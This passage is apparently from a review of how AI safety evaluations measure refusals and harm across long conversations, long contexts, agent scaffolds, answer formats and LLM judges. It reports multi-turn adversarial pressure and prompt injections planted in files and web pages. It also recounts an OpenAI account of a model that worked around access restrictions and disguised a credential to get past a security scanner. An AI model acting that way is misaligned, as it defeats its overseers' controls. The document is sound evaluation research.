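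The cause is harder to establish because four things usually increase together. As the number of turns grows, so does the context length, since the model processes the whole conversation each time it answers. If the user wants something harmful, repeated requests and new justifications increase the pressure on the model to comply. The context also contains more of the model's own earlier answers, including any harmful ones.

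These four can also occur separately. A user who pastes in a long report and asks one question creates a long context in a single turn. Someone who chats about gardening for fifty turns before asking for something harmful applies no pressure until the last message. The causes also call for different remedies. A developer could address context length by shortening the context, pressure by watching for repeated requests, or earlier harmful answers by removing them from the history.

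### More turns mean more chances to fail

Extra turns raise the chance of a failure in the same way as the repeated attempts described earlier. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply 2% of the time at every turn (an invented figure), and that the turns are independent. The chance of at least one harmful reply is then 2% for one turn, 10% for five, 18% for ten and 64% for fifty. A tester who counts conversations with any harmful reply will see the rate climb with length, even though the model is as safe at turn fifty as at turn one. That count helps estimate how many conversations go wrong, but testers need to measure the risk at each turn to tell whether safeguards weaken.

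Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, used this kind of count to test seven models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 2 and GPT-4o, in 6,300 conversations about sexual content, misinformation and violence. Another model played a user with one of 32 personalities and tried to draw out a harmful reply. The share of conversations with at least one harmful reply was 5.7% with a limit of five turns, 6.7% with six and 7.9% with seven. Jindal and colleagues conclude that safety decreases steadily as conversations get longer, though they mention that extra turns may simply give the user more opportunities to draw out a harmful reply.

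The extra turns are enough to explain the whole rise, since each is another chance for the conversation to go wrong. If 5.7% of five-turn conversations go wrong and the risk per turn is constant, then 6.8% should go wrong at six turns and 7.9% at seven. The calculation is rough, because some conversations may have ended before the limit and the figures combine very different models. In the two Phi-3 models, the rate rose from 6.6% to 11.5%, more than the 9.1% expected from a constant risk, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Conversations with refusals also became more common, rising from 13.8% to 19.7% for GPT-4o, as expected if each turn is another chance to refuse.

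*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with more recent models, of AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. Liao and colleagues used language models to create 1,300 settings, each with a user, a companion character and a situation meant to provoke one type of harm. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, with instructions to aim for that harm, and the ten models that played the companion were not told they were in a test. The researchers generated a new dialogue for every setting at 1, 3, 5 and 7 turns, so the longer dialogues are not continuations of the shorter ones.

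An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, labeled a whole dialogue unsafe if the companion showed the targeted behavior. Its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 390 dialogues. The table gives the share of unsafe dialogues for five of the models and the average for all ten. The last column is calculated from the one-turn rates, assuming that each further turn carries the same independent risk.

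| Model | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 7 turns | 7 turns at constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 5.4% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5% | 7.0% | 8.2% | 8.1% | 22% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.6% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 18.5% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0% | 25.6% | 32.8% | 39.0% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 40.5% | 51.3% | 57.9% | 84% |
| Average of all ten | 9.8% | 19.7% | 25.1% | 28.1% | 44% |

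The average almost tripled between one turn and seven, but in nine of the ten models the increase was smaller than a constant risk per turn would produce. In the tenth, MiniMax-M3, it was only slightly larger. A tester who stopped at one turn would have missed most of the failures, but the rise alone doesn't show that the models became less safe as the dialogues went on.

The timing of the failures also doesn't show that safety weakens as a conversation gets longer. Among the unsafe seven-turn dialogues, 16% first went wrong in the first reply, 40% in the second or third, 28% in the fourth or fifth, and 16% in the sixth or seventh. With an overall failure rate of 28.1%, these shares imply that about 5% of dialogues failed at the first turn. Of the dialogues still safe, about 6% failed at each of the next two turns, 5% at each of the two after that, and 3% at each of the last two. The most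 vulnerable models and settings tend to fail early, leaving the dialogues least likely to fail, so the lower rate in later turns doesn't mean that any one dialogue got safer.

The first-turn figures also suggest that dialogues of different lengths differed in other ways. About 5% of the seven-turn dialogues failed in the first reply, compared with 9.8% of the one-turn dialogues. The simulated user may have pressed harder when it had only one message, or the judge may sometimes have cited a later, clearer failure in the longer dialogues instead of the first one.

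Results from simulated conversations depend heavily on which model plays the user. On a tenth of the settings, with three of the companion models, 18.7% of dialogues were unsafe when Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user and 5.1% were unsafe when GPT-4o mini did. The ratio between these rates is larger than the ratio between the rates at seven turns and one turn. Liao and colleagues chose the simulator that caused the most failures.

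The harms in this study are also unusual. More than half of GPT-5.6 Luna's failures fall under infidelity, a category for companion characters that declare their love for someone other than the user. That model's rates are therefore weak evidence of how it responds to requests for dangerous information.

### Pressure over 51 replies

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, followed much longer conversations and measured safety reply by reply, so their figures don't change merely because longer conversations have more replies. They tested three fairly small open-weight models on two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about building a weapon. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, labeled every reply.

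The study gives lengths as "depth", which counts single messages, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st. For the short conversations, the researchers generated two versions of every message, then two responses to each of those, and so on. This produced 2,048 paths through each conversation, and they repeated the process ten times for each model and request. That becomes impossible for long conversations, so they sampled 2,500 separate ones for each model and request instead. These are the shares of safe replies at the first, sixth and 51st reply:

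| Model | Medical advice | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90% → 46% → 28% | 100% → 55% → 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% → 43% → 22% | 100% → 61% → 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 85% → 38% → 15% | 100% → 52% → 36% |

Unlike the companion study, this one provides direct evidence that later replies were less safe. Most of the decline came early. On the medical request, Llama lost 57 points between the first reply and the sixth, and another 21 over the next 45 replies. A six-turn test would have revealed the main problem, but it would have overstated how safe all three models were later on.

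The conversations continued after the first unsafe reply, so the later figures combine conversations that already contained an unsafe reply with ones that did not. A low share of safe replies at the end could mean that in most conversations the model never returned to safe replies after its first unsafe one, or that models kept switching between safe and unsafe replies. Salmani and Lewis recommend that future tests measure both the time to the first unsafe reply and recovery afterwards.

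Salmani and Lewis also looked at whether the user's messages could explain the decline. Llama Guard labeled more of these messages safe as the conversations went on. After 15 to 20 turns, it labeled about half or more of them safe for much of the remaining conversation, yet the model's replies kept getting less safe. If only the latest message mattered, the replies should have become safer. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the conversation history also affected the replies, perhaps because a model that has already made a concession is more likely to make another.

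This evidence is suggestive at best. A short follow-up asking for more detail can look harmless on its own but still pursue the harmful goal. The classifier may also have judged late replies more harshly because of the adversarial conversation around them, and no human annotators checked its labels.

Salmani and Lewis don't attribute the change to length alone, because the number of turns, the user's messages and the model's earlier answers all changed together. Their study didn't test conversations in which the user chats harmlessly for fifty turns before making the request. It also covers only two requests, with thousands of conversations for each, so its averages are precise but may not hold for other requests. Marx and Dunaiski's language experiments, described earlier, also found much more harm in multi-turn conversations than in single requests, but they started from conversations already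 known to work as attacks.

### Long contexts without pressure

A tester can increase the context length without adding turns or pressure by putting extra text around a single request. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) paired each of 1,543 risky instructions with web documents on the same subject that averaged 5,424 words. All 16 models tested, most of them from 2024, gave safe replies less often with the documents than without them. The rate of safe replies fell from 73.7% to 40.4% for GPT-4o, from 89.9% to 77.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and from 74.2% to 13.4% for Llama-3.1-8B.

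The comparison exaggerates the effect, because each model had two chances to fail each long case but only one to fail each short case. Lu and colleagues ran every long case with the instruction before the document and again with it after, and counted the case as safe only if both replies were safe. If the documents had made no difference and the two runs were independent, GPT-4o's safe rate would have fallen from 73.7% on the short cases to 54% (0.737 × 0.737) on the long ones. In practice, a request that gets a safe reply once is likely to get one again, so the second run alone should lower the rate by less than this. GPT-4o's actual rate on the long cases was 40.4%, and every other model except Mixtral-8x7B also scored below the square of its short-case rate. The documents therefore did make most of the models less safe.

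Lu and colleagues then tested whether the content of the added text mattered, apart from its length. For 400 of the instructions, they gave four models random words, an unrelated document or a related document, all of equal length. In all four models, safety was lowest with the related document and about the same with the random words as with the unrelated document. A related document may lower safety more because it supplies harmful material that the model only has to summarize or rewrite.

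A test of length used 200 of the longest cases, with each document shortened to its most relevant paragraphs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words, but adding more text had little further effect. The two Llama 3.1 models kept becoming less safe as the text grew. The paragraphs added to the longer versions were progressively less relevant, so length itself probably contributed to the Llama models' decline.

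Much longer contexts produced stranger results. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested four models from 2025 on harmful tasks, such as making and posting a fake video, that required several steps with simulated tools. They added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding, which in the main test was random text placed after the task.

GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the harmful tasks without padding and nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens of padding. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only to about half the original rate according to its results section. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length up to 150,000 tokens, the longest padding it could handle. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate changed little until the text approached the model's limit of 128,000 tokens, then rose sharply.

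These changes are weak evidence about safety because the padding also reduced the models' general ability. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok's fell to zero. Grok's score on harmful tasks also fell sharply, so when it stopped refusing, it mostly tried the harmful task and failed. GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may also reflect confusion. With 800,000 tokens of padding, it refused less often than with 200,000, although its ability had declined further. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals.

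Padding after the task resembles a user pasting a huge document below a request. Padding before the task is closer to a long conversation history, and it damaged performance more slowly in the two models tested with both positions. Neither arrangement includes multiple conversational turns. The clearest safety concern from this study is that a small share of refusals came only after the model had started using its tools. Long contexts made these late refusals relatively more common, especially in Grok.

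Neergaard and colleagues ran the opposite test, adding turns without pressure. They asked three small open-weight models 999 yes-or-no questions, either immediately or after 5, 10, 15 or 20 turns, and measured accuracy rather than refusal. The earlier turns included procedural small talk, discussion of the question's subject or of invented things, and hints at the wrong answer.

Accuracy often rose as conversations got longer. Phi-4-mini improved in all four kinds of conversation, and DeepSeek-LLM-7B improved in three. Qwen2.5-7B became more accurate with longer small talk but less accurate with longer misleading conversations. It also said "I don't know" less often as the misleading conversations got longer, so more of its errors came with apparent confidence. The content of the earlier turns therefore affected accuracy more than their number did. These experiments don't test refusal, which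 could behave differently.

### Do a model's own earlier answers matter?

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of a model's earlier answers using counterfactual replay, which involves changing part of a finished conversation's history, rerunning the rest and checking whether the outcome changes. The study measured performance on ordinary tasks such as coding, mathematics and database queries, so it provides no direct evidence about safety.

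Li and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In the original conversations, a simulated user revealed each task piece by piece. All five models scored 0.14 to 0.22 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when they received the full task in one message. The researchers then kept every user message unchanged, replaced every model answer except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write a new final answer.

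The average score rose slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577, over 2,973 conversations, but individual results changed much more. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 51% of the failed conversations now succeeded, and 15% of the successful ones now failed. Scores rose by 0.22 on function-calling tasks and fell by 0.13 on coding, perhaps because it is useful to keep an earlier draft of a program.

Removing the answers also shortened the context, which might have caused the improvement. To check, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original answer. In the 264 conversations where they compared the two versions, the score rose by 0.069 with the short replacements and by 0.068 with the long ones, so the shorter context doesn't explain the gain.

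They also replaced one answer at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the final score. This is partly because each conversation had about six answers to replace, and so about six chances to improve. Some of the improvements may also be due to chance. When the researchers ran 60 of the replacements with large effects three times each, only 43 had the same type of effect every time. On average, 58% of the replacements in a conversation changed nothing and 11% made the result worse.

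The study shows that Salmani and Lewis's idea is plausible for safety, because a model's own answers can change what it does later even when the user's words and the amount of text stay the same. But it can't show how much this matters for harmful requests, or in which direction. A model might be more likely to give a harmful answer after already giving one, or to refuse after already refusing. The effects also varied greatly between models. On average, DeepSeek V3.2 did worse without its earlier answers, and the other four did better.

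A safety version could replay recorded adversarial conversations, replace the harmful answers with refusals and compare the final replies. "Acknowledged" would be a bad replacement, because after a harmful request it reads as agreement. Keeping the user's messages fixed causes another problem, because a user who had received a refusal would not then ask for more detail about the second step. Li and colleagues point out that their estimates leave out any change in what the user would have said.

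Testers can separate the four parts of conversation length by ending every test with the same harmful request and varying what comes before it:

| What comes before the final request | Turns | Context | Pressure | Earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | short | none | none |
| An unrelated document | 1 | long | none | none |
| Unrelated harmless conversation | 20 | long | none | harmless |
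| Repeated harmful requests, all refused | 20 | long | high | refusals |
| Repeated harmful requests, some answered | 20 | long | high | some harmful |

The difference between the first two rows shows the effect of context length, and the third row adds turns. The fourth row adds pressure, which also requires changing the model's earlier replies from harmless chat to refusals. The last two rows should contain the same user messages, worded to make sense after either a refusal or an answer, so that only the model's earlier replies differ. All the long versions should have the same number of tokens. The tester should score only the final reply, so that each version has one chance to fail.

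## Do agent software, tools and answer format change measured safety?

A bare model receives a prompt and returns text. In an agent, software between the user and the model may call the model many times for one request, set the text of each call, and carry out actions the model chooses, such as searching a database or sending an email. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes such agents as systems that use a language model to reason through problems, plan, use tools and carry out tasks.

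A model's safety score may not hold for an agent built on it, because the model sees different text and can do harm through actions as well as writing. Lee and colleagues found that running models as chemistry agents changed the rate of harmful responses by tens of percentage points for some models and hardly at all for others. A larger experiment with simpler scaffolds helps explain this variation.

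### Three scaffolds and four benchmarks

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models directly and in three scaffolds. ReAct lets a model reason, take an action and read the result for up to five rounds. Its only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt, and models used a tool in about a quarter of runs. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model checks the answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first copy may then revise it once. In map-reduce, one call breaks the question into sub-questions, "workers" answer these separately without seeing the original question, and a "reducer" decides on a final answer using the original question and the workers' answers.

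The models, as of February 2026, were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 4 Maverick. They answered 2,617 test items from four benchmarks. BBQ tests social bias with short passages about people, some of which don't give enough information to answer the question. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. A set of opinion questions, in which the user first states a view, tests sycophancy. The last benchmark, which combines XSTest and OR-Bench, has 375 harmless prompts that a model should answer and 125 harmful ones it should refuse.

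Across 60,112 scored evaluations, models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when used directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat setups within 2 points of each other as equivalent, and ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold both met that standard when compared with direct use. Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

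However, the averages hide larger changes on individual benchmarks. These are the changes from direct use, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias (BBQ) | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| Refusal (XSTest and OR-Bench) | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

The multi-agent scaffold looks equivalent to direct use because its gains on truthfulness and sycophancy offset most of its loss on bias. Only four of the eight separate results for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold met the 2-point standard.

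The refusal score has a similar problem because three quarters of its prompts are harmless. A scaffold that makes models refuse less will tend to score better, even if the models also refuse fewer harmful requests. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2's over-refusal rate improved from 57.1% to 37.1%, but Llama 4's refusal of harmful prompts fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

The multi-agent scaffold's lower accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, looks more like excess caution than prejudice. Accuracy rose slightly on questions the passage left open, but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions it answered. In a follow-up, Gringras compared scaffolds that all made four calls but had different review instructions, and found that the wording of the instructions mattered more than the number of calls. Mild instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. Instructions to look hard for bias lowered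 it by 2 to 22 points, and models more often said the answer was unknown when the passage gave it.

### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, but the map-reduce scaffold usually didn't pass the answer options to its workers. Gringras traced 150 questions through the scaffold. 75 of them had options when they entered it, but at most five inputs at any worker position did. Without the options, the workers answered an open question, and the reducer had to turn their answers into a choice.

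To test whether the missing answer options caused the drop, Gringras added them to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them, and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models. Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce and the options restored. DeepSeek's counts were 162, 101 and 141. Restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss in four models and none of it in Llama 4. These estimates are imprecise (GPT-5.2's 40% could be anywhere from 4% to 67%).

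Missing options therefore explain much of the drop, but not all of it. In a separate experiment on BBQ, models that answered without options were safe 99% of the time, so removing the options should not by itself have made them more biased. But under map-reduce, DeepSeek's rate of biased answers to unanswerable questions rose from 2.7% to 28.9%, so something must also go wrong when the scaffold splits the question or recombines the answers.

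Scaffolds with the same name can have very different effects. Gringras also tested a map-reduce chain built with LangChain, a widely used toolkit, in which the workers receive the original question. It lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by 4 points on the same 50 BBQ questions, while Gringras's own map-reduce version lowered it by 28. Real users rarely attach lettered options to their requests, so losing the options is mostly a problem for tests. But a scaffold that drops the options could also drop the sentence that reveals a request's harmful purpose. Testers can check for this by reading what each worker receives.

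### When the model has to pick an option

Answer format also changes scores when no scaffold splits the task. Gringras gave five of the models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. These are the shares of safe or correct answers:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

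The gaps range from about 5 to 20 points, and on sycophancy the format changed which model scored best. GPT-5.2 led Opus 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple-choice form, but Opus led 75.0% to 60.0% in open-ended form. A fifth set, of ten factual questions about AI, showed almost no gap but was too small to rule one out.

We can't tell how much of each gap comes from a change in the models' answers. A program scored the multiple-choice tests by reading the chosen letter, while an LLM judge scored the open-ended replies, so a lenient judge could produce part of the gap. The format itself could also affect sycophancy, because the multiple-choice version shows the model the answer that would please the user.

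None of these items involves a request for dangerous help, but other work suggests that answer format affects refusal too. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The models selected an answer letter partway through their layers, and the internal signs of refusal failed to form. Whether a model chose the correct letter also didn't predict whether it would refuse the open-ended version of the question. The paper concludes that such tests mainly measure a model's knowledge and recommends adding open-ended tests.

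Deployed software can impose the same constraint, for instance by making the model sort each case into one of a few categories. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) argues that such software may weaken refusal if it gives the model no valid way to refuse or pass the case to a person. Training can help, but in the paper's pilot, a model trained only on refusals in this format began to refuse harmless multiple-choice questions. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data removed the over-refusal and kept the safety gain.

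### Two models that moved in opposite directions

Map-reduce barely changed the average sycophancy score, but only because large changes in individual models canceled out. The share of answers that resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2% in Opus and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% in Llama 4.

One possible reason is that some models copied the user's politics, values or opinions into the sub-questions. Opus did this for 50% of the items and Llama 4 for 26%. Across the five models, answers agreed with the user 75% of the time when the sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, and 60% when they didn't. But Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and models may have been more likely to agree with the user on those items anyway. Llama 4 also had little room to get worse.

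Cancellation also affects the study's finding that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. (A later section explains what such shares mean.) The benchmark's share is large partly because the benchmarks define safety differently and some are much harder than others, with direct scores of 90.8% on BBQ and 33.8% on sycophancy. The scaffold's share is small because two of the three scaffolds barely changed the average, but for DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst of the four setups differed by 47.5 points.

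Gringras also estimated how reliably a combined safety score would rank the models if the benchmarks and scaffolds were different. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. That is too uncertain to support a decision about whether to release a model.

### What a keyword detector would have found

An earlier version of the study identified refusals by searching for typical phrases, while the current version uses an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash. Over 11,622 replies, the two methods agreed only modestly (κ = 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Agents often write long passages of reasoning, which a phrase search can easily misclassify as partial compliance.

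Scoring by keywords instead of with the judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings in the study. For example, keyword scoring put the shift in DeepSeek's behavior on borderline prompts at 14.2 points in one direction, while the judge put it at 3.6 points in the other. By keywords, 39.3% of the intermediate calls leaked information, compared with 4.4% by the judge's count. The fifth finding, a fall in over-refusal under map-reduce, appeared under both methods, at 15.3 points by keywords and 13.7 by the judge.

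The judge is also imperfect. Its agreement with GPT-5.2 was only moderate (κ = 0.49) on a small sample of the refusal benchmark. Still, the result is a reason to trust Lee and colleagues' harm rates for their chemistry agents more than their refusal rates, which also came from keywords.

### What the study leaves out

*Safety Under Scaffolding* measured bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and over-refusal. Only 125 of its 2,617 items were harmful requests, so it provides little evidence about whether agents help with weapons, fraud or hacking. Its scaffolds were also basic. The ReAct scaffold had no access to websites or databases, so its small average effect doesn't show that tools are harmless.

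Gringras built most of the test software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, and this may have favored Opus in ways that are hard to detect. Leaving Opus out reduced the map-reduce effect to 5.6 points. The sycophancy results exclude Gemini 3 Pro because an older Gemini model had answered those questions by mistake.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent with tools can decline a request in its reply and still carry it out. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared chat refusals with tool use in five models, using 2,304 prompts. A model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted whether it used tools safely. In some cases, the gap between chat refusal and safe tool use was 66% of the requests that the model had refused in chat.

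The same paper also measured the internal signal that accompanies a refusal in chat. In four of the five models, this signal was weaker when the model was choosing an action. But restoring it stopped only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, so the weaker signal can't fully explain them.

A model can even refuse in writing and make the harmful tool call in the same turn. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested open-weight models and found that 33.6% of the harmful tool calls that went ahead came with a genuine written refusal. A tester who read only the text would have counted these as refusals. The damage depends on the tool, since looking up a web page is less serious than sending money.

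The opposite mistake is to count inability as refusal. An agent may say that it lacks the right tool and then explain how to do the task by hand. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a response as a refusal only when the model objects to the harm, and separately checks whether the model called the function that would carry out the request.

### The safety institutes' agentic exercise

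The same distinction matters for the safety institutes' test of agents, which followed their conversational exercise in ten languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how two unnamed models, a larger closed one (Model A) and a smaller open one (Model B), handled 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information, and the tools were simulated.

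Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent read contained a malicious instruction. A third kind were innocent requests that were easy to handle unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

Human annotators decided whether each run passed. Model A's pass rate ranged from about 33% to 57% depending on the language, and Model B's from about 14% to 35%. English had a slightly higher overall pass rate than the other languages, but only because of Model A. No language was consistently safer across task types.

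The report contrasts these results with about 99% in the earlier conversational exercise, which was the best figure for any combination of model and risk type. The comparable figure for agents is about 60% to 70%, rather than the 57% and 35% for whole languages. Seah and colleagues suggest that agents may be harder to keep safe, but they note that the two exercises used different models, topics and numbers of tasks.

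The scoring differed too. The conversational exercise rated replies for safety and relevance. In the agentic one, an agent passed a malicious task only if it refused outright. On tasks that were easy to handle unsafely, it failed if it couldn't use the tools. Annotators marked some technical failures as impossible to assess, but the institutes still included these in the total when they calculated pass rates. Agents failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks in English, and mistakes in translating the tools caused some of the failures in other languages. A pass rate of 35% therefore doesn't mean that the agent did harm in the other 65% of tasks.

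*Behavior Beyond Text* gives better evidence that agents are less safe, because it compared the same requests in chat and with tools. The institutes could have done the same for some of their tasks, which they had made by turning questions about how to do something harmful into instructions to do it.

The simulation may also have affected behavior. One agent created a false identity and used it in a simulated official application, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". In English, annotators found at least two such cases in Model A and five in Model B. An agent that treats the task as an exercise might refuse less than it would in real use. The institutes recommend using more realistic tools and judging the whole sequence of actions, because an agent can behave unsafely even when the outcome is harmless.

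### Failures that appear only in long runs

The institutes' tasks were short compared with the work some agents now do over hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes problems with an unreleased model designed for such work. OpenAI's existing tests missed these problems, which appeared only when staff began using the model under monitoring.

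In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had given up when they reached these restrictions. A test that ended at the first obstacle would have recorded the same safe result for this model and the earlier ones.

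In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner. OpenAI notes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the result. A test that scores replies or actions one at a time would miss this kind of failure.

OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, a problem that a single prompt can't reveal. In these runs, the model's own work fills the context, whereas the padded contexts in the previous section made one task longer.

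After pausing access, OpenAI built new tests from these incidents, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can stop it. When OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the misses minor. But OpenAI was assessing its own model and gives no rates, so its account shows that these failures happen but not how often.

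An outside tester could measure how often an agent breaks a restriction by stating the restriction at the start, blocking the easiest way to finish the task, and varying how long the agent works. The tester should record when the agent broke the restriction, not just whether it did, because longer runs, like longer conversations, give more chances to fail.

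## How much of a measured shift can come from the measurement?

Every rate in the preceding sections depends on how the study labeled replies, how it chose prompts and how many it used. Any of these can make the measured rates differ between two levels of an attribute when the model behaves the same at both, or hide a real difference.

### A judge that is worse in one language

Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests in both English and isiZulu, and that one LLM judge labels all the replies. The judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it labels harmful, and its specificity is the share of other replies that it labels not harmful. If H is the true harmful-response rate, the judge's labels will on average give

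reported rate = H × sensitivity + (1 − H) × (1 − specificity)

In this invented example, the judge has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity in English, but only 60% and 90% in isiZulu. The reported rates are then

English: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 10.8%
isiZulu: 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 15.0%

A tester would conclude that isiZulu makes the model more harmful. The judge misses more harmful replies in isiZulu, but most replies are harmless, so the extra false alarms outnumber the extra misses. If the judge's sensitivity had fallen to 60% but its false-alarm rate had stayed the same as in English, the measured isiZulu rate would have been 7.8%, and the model would have looked safer in isiZulu than in English.

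The formula can also be solved for the true rate:

H = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for screening tests. The correction recovers the 10% in both languages only if the tester uses the judge's accuracy in each language. A tester who applied the judge's English accuracy to the isiZulu replies would get 14.8%, and the false difference between the languages would grow from 4.2 points to 4.8.

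*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same problem in real data, with two models in place of two languages. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting both models' scores with the same figures for the judge's accuracy put Gemma 33 points behind. A method that used human labels for each model separately got the direction right but overestimated Gemma's lead, at about 15 points.

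Measuring a judge's accuracy takes many human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the uncertainty that remains after correcting for the judge's errors. If people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies in each language, and the number of test prompts is unlimited, the 95% margin of error in the invented example is about 3 points for English and 11 for isiZulu. The margin is wider for isiZulu because the judge is less accurate in that language.

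### Judges and human annotators in the joint exercise

The safety institutes' exercise in ten languages tested its LLM judge as well as the two models. Vij and colleagues report that the judge's labels differed from those of human annotators 18.9% of the time in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and no more than 5% in English, Cantonese, Kiswahili and Malay. These rates may combine disagreements about whether a reply was acceptable with disagreements about whether it was a refusal. The French annotators agreed with the judge about acceptability 97% of the time, but on two of the three prompt sets they disagreed with it about whether replies were refusals in 8% of cases.

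The Japanese team published full counts for one set of 400 prompts:

| Japanese replies | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, by human label | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable, by judge | 41 | 11 |
| Refusals, by human label | 152 | 224 |
| Refusals, by judge | 67 | 150 |

The judge caught only 51% of the unacceptable replies from one model and 37% from the other. Human annotators agreed every time it labeled a reply unacceptable or a refusal. Without human review, the first model's measured rate of unacceptable replies in Japanese would have been 10% instead of 20%. The annotators could see the judge's labels while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree with it, so the judge's true error rates could be higher.

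The judge's most common error was to accept a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. In one Telugu case, it accepted a step-by-step answer about making a deceptive advertisement because the answer ended with a note on ethics. Other errors varied by language. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals unless they came at the start of the reply. In Kiswahili, it counted far more replies as refusals than the annotators did, and marked some safe replies as unsafe. Because these errors run in different directions, they can create a false difference between languages.

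A judge can also hide a difference. In an early summary of the exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) said the automated results looked fairly similar across languages until human experts found discrepancies, especially in Telugu and Farsi. The final safety figures used the human labels, so they avoid these errors. But *TukaBench*, the study of African languages, relied on a judge that agreed with native speakers about 65% of the time. The study found a 1.4-point rise in harmful answers, which is small enough that the judge's errors could have produced it.

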